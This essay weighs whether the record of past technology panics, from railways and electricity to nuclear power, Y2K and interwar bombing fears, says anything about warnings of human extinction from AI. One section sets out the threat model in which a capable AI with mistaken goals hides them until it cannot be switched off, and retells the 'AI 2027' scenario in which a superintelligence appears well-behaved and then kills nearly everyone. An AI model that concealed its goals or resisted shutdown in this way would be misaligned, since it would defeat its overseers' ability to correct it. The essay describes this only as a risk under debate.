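# Does the record of past technology panics bear on fears of human extinction from AI?

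## The argument from past panics and the objection to it

The argument from past panics is a common reply to warnings that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. The argument is that people have always feared new technology, that those fears came to nothing, and that the fear of AI is another of the same kind. Objectors answer that the earlier fears were about lesser things, such as nerves, morals and jobs, whereas the most serious claim about AI is that it could escape human control or kill everyone. Whether that difference undermines the comparison depends partly on history and partly on how to reason from past cases to a new one.

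### Panics, alarms and base rates

A technology panic is a period when much of the public is alarmed about a new technology and the alarm later looks exaggerated. Grady and Castro (2023) write in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* that these panics usually fade as the public gets used to the technology, it becomes clear that alarmists overstated the risks, and newspapers lose interest, though they rarely correct what they printed. They thought generative AI, which produces text, images or music from a simple prompt, had set off such a panic, and they advised lawmakers to hold off on new rules for it until the hysteria had passed.

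Calling a warning a "panic" implies that it was wrong. The share of technology panics that proved justified is therefore close to zero by definition, and nobody can learn anything about AI from that. A fair version of the argument has to start from a wider term, "alarm", meaning any public or expert warning that a technology will cause serious harm, whether or not it proves right. Early warnings about asbestos were alarms in this sense, as were those about bicycles.

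In forecasting, a reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Suppose a bus came late on 30 of the last 100 mornings. The base rate of lateness is 30 per cent, and a passenger who knows nothing else about tomorrow should put the chance of a late bus at about 30 per cent. But suppose also that ten of those mornings were snowy, and that the bus came late on eight of them. If it is going to snow tomorrow, the passenger could use all 100 mornings as the reference class, which gives 30 per cent, or only the snowy ones, which gives 80 per cent. Most of the dispute about past panics is over which reference class to use.

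### The argument in premises

People usually make the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it needs something like the following:

1. Important new technologies have regularly set off alarms.
2. Nearly all of those alarms proved false or greatly exaggerated.
3. The warning that AI could kill everyone or escape human control is another alarm of the same kind.
4. If alarms of some kind have nearly always been wrong, then a new alarm of that kind is probably wrong, unless there is special evidence in its favour.
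5. Therefore, without such evidence, the warning about AI is probably wrong.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims. Premise 4 is the passenger's rule of thumb, which few people would dispute. Premise 3 puts AI into the class, and it depends heavily on the phrase "of the same kind". The conclusion is modest because it gives only a probability, which evidence about AI itself could overturn.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published in June 2023. Many of the start-ups he invests in depend on AI (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen (2023) wrote that every new technology that matters "has sparked a moral panic", and he described such a panic as a contagion that persuades people the technology will destroy the world, society, or both. He added that the present panic about AI is not the first. He considers a moral panic irrational because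 it takes "what may be a legitimate concern" and inflates it into hysteria. He also conceded that many new technologies did lead to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. People who repeat the argument tend to omit this concession.

Within days Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and well-known teacher of machine learning, endorsed the essay. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a letter to his readers, Ng (2023) wrote that Andreessen "makes a sound argument" that a predictable moral panic has followed each new technology. He pointed to Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old alarms, including the fear that lifts cause brain fever. He was more worried than Andreessen about lost jobs. His main reason for doubt, though, is that he cannot see how AI would bring about extinction, and he lists the comparison with past panics last among four objections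 from other people. The current fears felt to him like a wave about ten years earlier, when Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking gave warnings, but he granted that this time prominent scientists shared them, and he promised to keep an open mind.

On the DealBook Summit's panel *The A.I. Revolution* (2024), Sarah Guo, the founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, called fears of apocalypse "quite typical when you look at technology historically". She gave trains and electricity as examples of technologies that people once thought would end the world.

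Writers were still using the argument in the autumn of 2026. Marie Boran (2026) wrote in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, a column for an Irish technology site, that there has always been some "unnecessary and overblown existential panic" about any new technology. Boran predicted that some columnist of the 2050s will look back on the present alarm as the "Great AI Panic", but conceded that it is new for the loudest alarms to come from the people who build the technology, rather than from outside moralists. Pitcher (2026), an Anglican priest and columnist, went further in dismissing the fear in *AI alarmism is all too human*. Pitcher described the history of technology as littered with apocalyptic warnings, and concluded that the fear of AI has less in common with earlier technology panics than with the paranoia of conspiracy theorists.

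Some dismissals of the danger sound like this argument but use a different reference class. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said of the people who forecast an AI catastrophe that "their track record is horrible" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). His charge is against a particular group of forecasters, and it can be answered only by checking their forecasts. President Trump made a similar charge on social media, saying that the "same people" who had said global warming would kill everyone within twelve years were now saying it of AI (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*). The political scientist John Mueller uses another class in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), which lists failed forecasts of the end of civilisation, most of them about war. The objection about lesser harms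 does not apply to Mueller's list, because those forecasts were about catastrophe.

### The claim about AI

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no mechanism, date or probability. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that it was kept short because people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text might make it easier. According to the organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. Later that year Meta's president of global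 affairs, Nick Clegg, compared the fear of AI to past moral panics over video games and the bicycle, as Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*.

By 2026 some of the warnings had become much more urgent. In September of that year Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the end of ...". Two days later *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

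Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that shape their future. The fear is that developers will build systems more capable than people at nearly everything, without being able to be sure that the systems have the goals they meant to give them. If the goals are wrong, a capable enough system would have reason to hide this until nobody can switch it off. "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how this could end. Pinker (2026) retells it as a sceptic in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. In one of the scenario's endings, a superintelligent AI behaves well enough that people believe they have given it the right goals. It cures most diseases, covers more and more land with factories and solar panels, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because humans have got in its way.

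People who take such outcomes seriously differ widely about the odds. Pinker reports that Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Hinton recently put the chance of societal collapse at 10 to 20 per cent, though Scribner notes that Hinton called such estimates a "wild guess".

An extinction-scale claim is that a technology could kill all humans or end civilisation beyond recovery. People might survive a loss of control over AI, but those who fear extinction from AI generally expect a loss of control to come first. A social-harm claim is that a technology will damage morals, minds, health, work or social order while humanity carries on. Many claims about AI are of this second kind, and a person can accept them while rejecting extinction-scale claims, as Ng does. His letter lists bias, job losses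 and concentration of power among AI's real risks.

### The objection

The objection need not deny premises 1 and 2. It disputes premise 3, and some of the best support for it comes from a writer who uses the panic argument. In *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, Magid (2024) begins with the 2023 statement on extinction, replies that doomsday scenarios are nothing new, and reviews examples from some two thousand years. In Magid's summary, the panics tend to involve fears for children, bodies, morals, privacy, mental faculties, jobs and social relationships. These are all social-harm claims, so the article mostly shows that people have heard warnings about harms other than extinction.

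Extinction would be much worse than brain fever, but pointing this out does little to weaken the argument from past panics, because every new case differs from the old ones in some respect. A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that someone offers as a reason to block or weaken an inference from one to the other. It succeeds only if the difference has to do with why the old cases turned out as they did, so the strongest form of the objection has to explain why the old alarms failed. On this account, critics of the telephone or the sewing machine were wrong because they underrated how well families, employers and schools would adjust to a new device. The warning about AI depends chiefly on whether engineers can give a very capable system the goals they intend, and whether anyone could stop it if they got this wrong. How well people adjusted to the telephone has no bearing on either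 question.

Objectors point to a second difference, which Ng and Boran conceded, in that many of the people warning about AI built the technology. Physicians warned that railway travel could drive passengers mad, but no body of leading railway engineers argued that trains might wipe out the human race.

Defenders of the panic argument can answer the objection in two ways. First, they can deny that the old alarms were only about social harm. Andreessen wrote of panics that the world would be destroyed and Guo of the end of the world, and if they meant this literally, their claims can be checked against what critics wrote at the time. Second, they can argue that the record is evidence about the people who raise alarms, and shows that humans reliably overrate the danger of whatever is new. This is harder to settle. Suppose a patient who has seen the doctor about twenty harmless rashes now complains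 of chest pain. The rashes are no evidence about the patient's heart, but they may be some evidence of how readily the patient worries. The doctor has to decide how much weight to give them, since people who worry easily can also have heart attacks.

### Three possible verdicts

One possible conclusion is that the record of past panics is irrelevant to claims about human extinction. If so, learning of a hundred more failed alarms about morals and nerves should not change anyone's estimate of the danger from AI at all. That conclusion holds only if the failed alarms have nothing in common with the new claim, either in how the technologies work or in how people come to fear them.

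On another view, the record is weaker evidence. Each failed alarm about social harm somewhat lowers the estimated probability of human extinction from AI, but by less than it lowers the estimate for a new claim of social harm, such as that chatbots will ruin children's spelling. Anyone who takes this view needs to say how much less, because "somewhat" could mean anything from a negligible reduction to a nearly complete one.

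The remaining view is that the record counts in full. On this view, a failed alarm counts the same whatever harm it alleged, so the warning about extinction belongs in the same class as the warning about spelling. Guo's remark, taken at face value, depends on this view.

None of the three settles whether AI is dangerous. A person who thinks the record irrelevant could still put the risk near zero because, like Ng, they haven't been shown how it would happen. Someone else could count every failed alarm, start from a low base rate, and still be frightened because the evidence about AI itself seemed strong enough to outweigh that base rate.

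## What earlier technology panics said would happen

The objection depends on the historical claim that people who feared earlier technologies expected damage to morals, minds, bodies or livelihoods, and hardly ever expected humanity to die out. Lists of funny quotations can't establish this, because people who collect old alarms pick the ones that now look silly. They are more likely to include the fear that lifts cause brain fever than the fear that a reactor will melt down. Their lists would therefore be full of small harms whatever earlier generations feared.

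The psychologist Amy Orben (2020) describes these episodes more fully in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. The public starts to worry about a new technology, and politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no general theory to build on, so they start over each time. Before they have anything useful to tell the politicians, a newer technology arrives and the public worries about that instead. Orben's examples run from writing in ancient Greece to social media, and most involve worries about young people.

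The table sorts ten alarms, several of them Orben's examples, by the harm people predicted. "Civilisational" means a general collapse of organised society that leaves survivors, whether or not they could rebuild it.

| Technology | Date | Who raised the alarm | What they said would happen | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | c. 370 BC | Plato, through the character of Socrates | People would neglect their memories and only seem wise | Mental |
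| Coffee houses | 1675 | Charles II of England | Idle customers would spread false reports and disturb the peace | Political, economic |
| Novels | 18th century | Critics of popular reading | Readers would become addicted, reckless and immoral | Moral, mental |
| Railways | 1820s–1860s | Doctors, newspapers, rural opponents | Travel would damage nerves and minds, and lines would upset country life | Bodily, mental, moral |
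| Electricity | 1889 | New York's public and press, Thomas Edison | High-voltage wires would kill workers and passers-by | Bodily |
| Radio | 1941 | Mary Preston, paediatrician | Children would become addicted, fearful and unhealthy | Mental, bodily |
| Comics | 1954 | Fredric Wertham, psychiatrist | Children would become maladjusted and delinquent | Moral, mental |
| Video games | c. 2002 | Some psychologists | Players would become aggressive | Moral, mental |
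| Civilian nuclear power | 1970s–1980s | Anti-nuclear campaigners | Radioactive pollution would cause mass disease, or end life on Earth | Bodily, extinction |
| Y2K bug | 1990s | Programmers, officials, survivalists | Computers would fail and take banks and power supplies with them | Economic, civilisational |

### Books, broadcasts and comics

Writing and coffee houses barely count as panics. The complaint about writing comes from Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, and one philosopher's argument is not evidence of widespread public alarm. The alarm over coffee houses came from the government and was about sedition rather than coffee. In December 1675 Charles II ordered them to close, complaining that they kept tradesmen from their work and that customers spread false reports about his government. Strong protests made him withdraw the order within a fortnight.

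Radio and comics fit the usual idea of a technology panic much better. Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She reported that the heavy consumers were more nervous and slept and ate worse. Wertham's attack on comic books reached legislators who wanted an explanation for juvenile delinquency, and Orben says it played a large part in the restrictive laws that followed. Adolescent aggression continued despite the laws. Carol Tilley, who later studied Wertham's papers, found that he had manipulated his evidence.

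The telephone drew similar complaints. Magid mentions a fear that it would make people deaf, and Cashmore, in *Mediaphobia*, cites the historian Michèle Martin on the belief that using it put women in moral danger. The media scholar Chas Critcher, quoted in the Australian magazine Overland, describes a standard course for such episodes in which a new medium finds a mass market and critics call its content criminal, violent or horrific and a danger to children. Fears of extinction hardly fit that pattern, but Critcher was describing fears about media, so there is no reason to expect the pattern to fit fears about power stations.

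### Railways

Railways are a better test than comics because they changed a whole country within a few decades and killed people in the process. The historian Ralph Harrington writes in *The Neuroses of the Railway* that opponents argued in environmental, medical or social terms, and shared a sense that railways were unnatural and at odds with the countryside, traditional communities, and the human mind and body.

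Roger Baxter's *Perceptions and Representations of Railways and Crime in Britain, 1820-1900* (2023) combines counts of newspaper reports with close reading of individual articles. The earliest condemnations of railways were rather vague and mostly concerned how unfamiliar they were. Later, people voiced their unease through stories about railway crime. These were first about the building of the lines, then fraud by the companies, then violence in the carriages, though the phases overlapped. Over the century, readers got used to the railway.

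The phrase "railway madness" covers two different fears. Some doctors thought that the jolting and speed of a train could injure the brain and drive a passenger mad. Passengers also dreaded being shut in a carriage with somebody who was already mad. Karen Baker (2017), a librarian at Britain's National Railway Museum, compiled a guide to the scholarship, which includes articles on railway madmen between 1860 and 1880, moral panic over women's safety in carriages, and accidents.

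Railway passengers had some reason to fear one another. A traveller in a closed compartment could not leave it or call for help while the train was moving. After Franz Müller murdered the banker Thomas Briggs in such a compartment in 1864, newspapers printed many complaints that the railway companies would not install a way to reach the driver. According to the National Railway Museum, an MP named Darby Griffith waved a railway key at opponents of reform and demanded to know whether it would be an offence to free himself with it after an accident. In 1868 Parliament required trains that ran long distances without stopping to have a means of communication.

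The medical theory was weaker, though doctors hadn't made up the symptoms. Grant's *The rise and fall of railway spine* reports that by 1864 British railways were killing 36 people and injuring 700 a year. Some passengers who seemed unharmed after a collision developed paralysis, tremors or memory loss days or weeks later. Surgeons argued for years over whether spinal damage or fright was the cause. Other explanations were more speculative. ianVisits' *How steam trains drove Victorians to acts of madness* quotes the psychiatrist Henry Maudsley, who reasoned in 1867 that a more complex mental organisation ought to be more liable to disorder.

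All of these harms were limited to people who travelled by train or lived near the line. None of Harrington's three kinds of argument concerns human survival, and there is no known claim that trains would wipe out humanity.

### Electricity

In October 1889 John Feeks, a lineman, was working among the wires above a Manhattan street when he touched a telegraph line that should have carried only a low voltage. The current killed him at once, and his body smouldered in the wires below for most of an hour in front of a crowd. New Yorkers accused the lighting companies of putting profit before safety and demanded that they bury their lines. Within months the city had crews cutting down overhead wires.

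Edison's company sold direct current, and he used the scare to argue against alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse sold. He claimed that burying high-voltage wires would only move the deaths into houses and shops. Edison stood to gain from the argument, but he seems to have believed that alternating current was too dangerous to use.

The crowd had just watched an electrocution and feared the overhead wires would cause more. Their alarm was justified, so it doesn't belong on a list of empty panics. Edison wrongly supposed that engineers could not make alternating current safe enough for homes, but neither he nor the crowd predicted the end of the world.

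### Nuclear power

Civilian nuclear power casts doubt on the premise. The physician Helen Caldicott (1979) wrote in *Nuclear Madness* that nuclear technology "threatens life on our planet with extinction". Her publisher describes the book, which first came out in 1978, as an instant classic about the dangers of nuclear power.

The harm she went on to describe is less extreme than extinction. She wrote that if present trends continued, air, food and water would soon contain enough radioactive pollution to be a far greater potential hazard to health than any plague in history. Plagues have killed a large share of the people they reached without killing everyone, so a hazard several times worse need not mean extinction. "Nuclear technology" can also include weapons, which may account for some of the force of her sentence. Still, she was a doctor writing about radiation and health, and she used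 the word "extinction" in a book mainly about reactors and their waste.

Isis International's *World without end*, which appeared in a feminist bulletin in 1980, reprints an article by another writer who thought it certain that the nuclear industry had put "all life on the verge of extinction". She or he believed that the chemical industry had done the same by damaging the ozone layer, and that carbon dioxide from burning fuel threatened to bake everyone. Governments later agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage ozone, and few people would now call concern about carbon dioxide a panic. It would be odd to dismiss the whole passage as hysteria because one part was exaggerated.

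People still dispute whether the lesser fear of nuclear power was exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reject the view that it was simply a mistake, because a major reactor accident can release large amounts of radiation, as happened at Chernobyl and Fukushima. They also argue that rising costs did more than public fear to stop American utilities from ordering reactors. This doesn't support the claim about extinction, but it means that critics of nuclear power were not all wrong in the way that critics of comics were.

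### The millennium bug

Programmers had long saved space by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have treated the year 2000 as 1900. Officials worried about banks, hospitals and power supplies. More excitable people expected aeroplanes to fall out of the sky and missiles to launch themselves, and some of them stockpiled food. Most of these fears stopped short of extinction, since people who stored food for the collapse of civilisation expected to survive it, but they went well beyond anything critics had blamed on radio.

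Magid, who counts Y2K among past scares, spent New Year's morning of 2000 at Hewlett-Packard's headquarters, where the chief executive assured reporters that nothing horrible had happened. People disagree about what this shows. The harm may have been averted, meaning that people prevented it by acting on the warning, or it may never have been coming, and the two look the same from the outside. Programmers had been working on the problem for over a decade before the public heard much about it. Governments spent billions on repairs, and Russia and the United States cooperated to keep date errors out of their missile-warning systems.

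Sceptics argue that countries and firms that had done little to fix the Y2K bug also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs answer that those places relied less on computers and often ran software that others had already fixed. In Sheffield, a date error led a hospital computer to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant women. The bug could evidently do serious damage where nobody had fixed it, though a wrong calculation in one hospital is far less serious than a failed power grid. Most likely, the repairs prevented a great many expensive failures, and civilisation would have survived without them. A tally that counts each past alarm as either true or false would therefore misrepresent this one.

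### Looking for extinction claims

In *Are AI safetyists crying wolf?* (8 January 2025), the podcast host Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse checked Sarah Guo's remark that people once thought trains and electricity would end the world. Hastings-Woodhouse worries about AI herself and was fairly sure beforehand that she would find no serious argument that trains would cause extinction. For railways, she found a fear that they would cause madness. For electricity, she tried every search term she could think of linking it to the end of the world and questioned the chatbot Claude at length, but found nothing. She also looked at Y2K, the scare over a particle collider, and civilian nuclear power, where she found no "credible concern" that reactors would end the world. In every case, she concluded, either some laypeople feared the end of the world while experts were largely unconcerned, or almost nobody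 feared it and the worries were about something smaller.

She is probably right about trains and electricity, though she admitted that her search was not exhaustive. A search like this is good at finding what people have already put online in modern words. But a Victorian preacher or pamphleteer who expected electricity to destroy mankind would not have written "existential risk", and may not have written in English. The essay also wrongly includes an elephant among the animals that Edison had electrocuted to discredit alternating current. The elephant in that story died in 1903, about a decade after the contest between alternating and direct current ended.

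A search that finds no extinction claims is stronger evidence that none were made if it was likely to find them. A reader might think there is a 50% chance that some nineteenth-century author made a serious extinction claim about electricity, and that a search of this kind would find such a claim 50% of the time. After the search fails, that reader should lower the chance to about 33%. If the search would have found such a claim 95% of the time, the chance should drop to about 5%. Caldicott's book is a reason to doubt that the search was that reliable. Hastings-Woodhouse may not have come across it, or she may not have thought it credible. If she left it out for the second reason, her finding is about which alarms deserved belief rather than which alarms people raised.

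A better test would choose the technologies in advance, draw a random sample of what people published about each, and have several readers classify the alleged harms without knowing what the study was meant to show. No published study appears to have done this for past technology panics. Orben's account is a narrative without counts. Baxter counted, but only for one technology in one country and only on the subject of crime. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) used Dutch surveys and news coverage to follow the reaction to ChatGPT. It reports that even newspapers' role in these panics is poorly documented.

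Hansen and Tickner have come closest to sorting past alarms systematically. They gathered 88 cases from health and the environment in which somebody had accused regulators of acting on a false alarm, and checked each against the scientific evidence. About a third were real risks and about another third were unsettled. Only four were false alarms: the American swine flu programme of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. That low number is weaker evidence against the belief that alarms are usually wrong than it looks, because a false alarm counted only if a government had acted on it. The baseless scare over autism and the measles vaccine is therefore not among the four. Hansen and Tickner also sorted the cases by how they turned out, so their results don't show how many of the warnings were about anything larger than illness or pollution.

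Researchers have done more of this work on AI than on earlier technologies. A study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) analysed 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024 for moral language and found AI more moralised than vaccines or genetically modified organisms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts news coverage by the kind of harm and puts existential risks at about 3.5 per cent of the total. With a share that small, a historian who sampled a few dozen articles about AI from the 2020s might find one or two about extinction, or none, and conclude that people had mostly worried about jobs and misinformation. If a small group of Victorian engineers had feared human extinction, a small sample of Victorian headlines could miss them in the same way.

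### Loose talk and vanishing peoples

Some apparent counterexamples are only figures of speech. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions the "existential fears" that accompanied the steam engine and, most notably, nuclear energy. For nuclear energy the phrase could mean fear of extinction. For the steam engine it more plausibly means unease about what place people would have in a world of machines. "The end of the world" can also mean different things. Some nineteenth-century Adventists, Protestants who expected Christ to return soon, connected railways with the end of the world because they thought the prophet Nahum's flaming chariots were trains. But they saw trains as a sign that the end was near and did not expect trains to cause it.

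People have long said that technology is out of control, although the objection treats loss of control as something new. Orben cites a survey from the 1990s in which 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop, and the philosopher Martin Heidegger said much the same in a 1955 speech. They meant that society cannot slow down its inventors, though people could still switch off any particular machine. The fear about AI is that people might not be able to switch it off, and of the ten alarms in the table, only the Y2K stories about missiles launching themselves are close to that fear.

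Fears of degeneration are harder to classify. Many Victorian doctors and writers believed that modern life was wearing people out and that their children would inherit the damage. Milne-Smith (2019), in *Work and Madness*, draws on asylum records, patients' accounts, doctors' writings and fiction, and connects this wider anxiety with the fear that overworked men would break down. The critic Max Nordau, who published *Degeneration* in 1892, counted the small shocks of railway travel among the causes. Yet he expected humanity to adapt, and thought that by the end of the twentieth century people would read a dozen square yards of newspaper a day and answer the telephone constantly without harm. Long before, a satirical pamphlet of 1674, written in the name of England's wives, had expressed a similar fear about coffee. It complained that the drink made men impotent and that the descendants of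 mighty ancestors would dwindle into apes and pygmies.

"Race suicide" went further, because it meant that a people would disappear. The American sociologist Edward Ross used the phrase in 1901 for a population that lets its birth rate fall until others replace it, and Theodore Roosevelt took it up to scold Americans who had small families. People who warned of race suicide feared that others would take their place, so theirs was not an extinction-scale claim. Those who thought civilisation depended on their own race would have seen it as a civilisational one. People who warned of race suicide mostly blamed city life, women's independence and contraception. Contraception is a technology, so the case has some relevance, but it is a poor match for a warning that a machine will kill everyone.

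### Which technologies the premise covers

For media and consumer technologies, the objection's premise holds up well. Critics of novels, radio, comics and video games said these would corrupt or sicken their users, and it is hard to see how any of them could have threatened the species. Railways and electricity could kill, but only people near a train or a wire. Nuclear power is the only technology in the table whose critics could point to radioactive material that spreads through air and water to people who never chose to use the technology, and some of those critics predicted extinction.

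This suggests that the harms people allege depend partly on what a technology could conceivably do. If so, the alleged harms in the usual lists are small largely because of the technologies chosen. Orben is a psychologist interested in children and screens, and people who collect funny quotations tend to choose technologies like the bicycle. War machines, nuclear weapons and the fear of overpopulation seldom appear in either kind of list, and a table of ten such cases would show much larger alleged harms.

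## Public alarms about the end of civilisation since 1914

A defender of the panic argument can base it on warnings about weapons, famine and pollution instead of fears about comics and bicycles. Many people who gave those warnings predicted that civilisation would collapse or that everyone would die. If they were wrong too, it hardly matters that critics of the telephone feared lesser harms.

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, made this reply at length in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026. His chronology runs from the weapons of the First World War through the atomic bomb, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming to AI. It omits fears that never gripped the public, such as disasters in particle accelerators. He finds much the same pattern each time. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy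 civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Then some of them, followed by activists, journalists and novelists, tell the public that it will happen soon, which the original argument did not show. People wait twenty or thirty years and then lose interest, in most cases although no one has refuted the original argument.

Landau-Taylor thinks the warnings about AI make the same jump from "possible" to "soon", but he doesn't conclude that they must be wrong. He writes that technology's power to destroy does grow over time, and that each prediction should be considered on its technical merits.

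### When the alarms began

According to Landau-Taylor, no fear that technology would destroy civilisation won a popular following before the First World War. Benjamin Franklin saw the first hot-air balloons and guessed that air power would transform war, but he hoped it would convince rulers of war's folly. The closest exception was the Victorian "coal question", the worry that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would collapse, which the public barely noticed although intellectuals all knew about it.

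A timeline by the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan (2020), *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, mostly bears this out. Human extinction became a subject of popular fiction in the 1810s, but the early causes were natural, such as the plague in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826). Moynihan's first example of someone imagining that humans might cause their own extinction is the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky, who in 1844 described an overcrowded species that uses up its resources and then blows itself up. The idea is therefore seventy years older than the war, though it seems to have belonged to a few writers. However, a timeline of landmark books is weak evidence about popular fear, because it would miss a scare spread through sermons and cheap newspapers.

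The two accounts differ more about what came next. Landau-Taylor writes that straight after 1918 nearly every Western thinker worried that war would destroy civilisation. Moynihan writes that the war made intellectuals ponder human extinction as "still a remote possibility", and that extinction became a matter of policy only with nuclear weapons. Both could be right, because Landau-Taylor is describing fear for civilisation and Moynihan fear for the species. People who predicted the end of civilisation between the wars rarely said whether they thought survivors could rebuild it, so it is often unclear whether they were predicting a disaster on the scale of extinction.

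### Four ways an alarm can turn out

Saying that all these warnings have "not come true" lumps together very different cases. A warning was wrong if the conditions it named came about and the harm did not follow, unless people averted the harm, as programmers probably did with many Y2K failures. A warning was partly right if much of the harm occurred but fell well short of the end of civilisation. It remains open if its conditions have not come about or its deadline has not passed. Open cases matter here because many warnings took the form "if there is another war, civilisation will end", which can be tested only if that war happens.

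### Bombers and poison gas

In *Shall we all commit suicide?*, Churchill (1924) wrote that mankind had for the first time acquired the tools to exterminate itself, though he gave no date for when this might happen. He imagined pilotless aircraft, chemical and biological weapons, and a bomb the size of an orange that could blast a township at a stroke. According to Freeman (2010), in *Churchill and the League of Nations*, League officials reprinted the magazine article as a pamphlet in the United States and distributed more than 250,000 copies there within two weeks. Churchill ended by stressing the importance of the League, so he thought there was a remedy.

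A year later the biologist J. B. S. Haldane made a more extreme claim. He wrote that if people could use the forces inside the atom, which nobody yet could, nothing short of divine intervention would save humanity from annihilation. The remark appears in Tyler Austin Harper's 2024 essay *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*. Haldane's condition came true in 1945, and humanity has survived the roughly eighty years since. He set no time limit, so the warning could still prove right, but "nothing short of divine intervention" already looks too strong.

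The most famous warning came from Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister who was then a senior minister. In *A Fear for the Future*, Baldwin (1932) told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He argued that bombers could fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so defenders would have to search up to hundreds of cubic miles of sky around each city, much of it perhaps cloudy. He thought this was impossible, and that the only defence left was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. He said the next war would wipe out European civilisation, through air power more than anything else. Clement Attlee said much the same in that debate. Landau-Taylor describes Attlee as prime minister at the time, but he took office in 1945.

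In Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* (2008), the historian Brett Holman describes a belief, widespread at the time, that a fleet of bombers would open the war by attacking London and other cities with explosives, incendiaries and poison gas. People expected hundreds of thousands of casualties and mass panic to force Britain to surrender within weeks. Airminded's *The Next War in the Air* adds that people feared "perhaps even extinction", but this meant the extinction of the nation.

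British officials estimated the casualties they feared from bombing because the government had to plan for hospital beds and coffins, so their predictions can be checked. Richard Titmuss traces the origin of these estimates in *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Britain's official history of the Second World War. In 1924 the Air Staff used the German raids of 1917 and 1918 to estimate fifty casualties per ton of bombs. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where that figure came from, but they kept multiplying it by rising estimates of the tonnage Germany could drop. That year a committee estimated 600,000 dead and 1,200,000 injured in sixty days. Eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms to local authorities.

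Another chapter by Titmuss, *Arithmetic of Stress*, reports that enemy attack killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. The committee's estimate implied 10,000 deaths a day. The Science Museum's *Preparing for the worst* reports that nearly 6,000 Londoners died in September 1940, the first month of the Blitz, or about 200 a day. Titmuss found that a ton of bombs on a large city had caused between fifteen and twenty casualties, and that Germany had dropped far fewer tons than the experts expected. Shelters and evacuation explain part of the gap. He attributed the rest to a lack of research and an exaggerated idea of German strength. The planners also greatly underestimated homelessness, which they had hardly considered. The bombs drove thirty-five people from their homes for every one they killed.

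The war Baldwin feared came, and European civilisation survived it, so his warning proved wrong. Landau-Taylor puts the dead at about seven per cent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as in the Thirty Years' War. Churchill was partly right. Nobody in 1924 could have exterminated mankind, but he foresaw weapons that could destroy a town at a stroke, and within 21 years one had destroyed Hiroshima. Baldwin had also predicted that "the stern test of war will break down all conventions", yet the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons held on Europe's battlefields throughout the Second World War. Fear of retaliation may have deterred their use more than the treaty did, but in either case people recognised the danger and refrained from using them.

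### The cobalt bomb

On 26 February 1950, shortly after President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, Leo Szilard and three other scientists discussed the weapon on a national radio programme. Szilard was one of the physicists who had pressed the American government to take up atomic research. Most elements become radioactive when they absorb the neutrons that a hydrogen bomb releases, and he pointed out that the bomb's makers could add one chosen for the purpose, such as cobalt (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1950). The explosion would then produce radioactive dust that stayed dangerous for years while it settled over the whole Earth. He estimated that fifty tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be plenty to kill everybody.

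In a footnote to the printed text, Szilard wrote that a person exposed to the dust would receive about 10,000 roentgens, a unit of radiation exposure, by the time the radioactivity died away. A dose of 1,000 roentgens would kill if it came all at once, but he noted that a dose spread over years has to be larger to kill. The expected dose was therefore less than ten times the lethal one, and that margin depended on the dust falling evenly and on people being unable to shelter from it.

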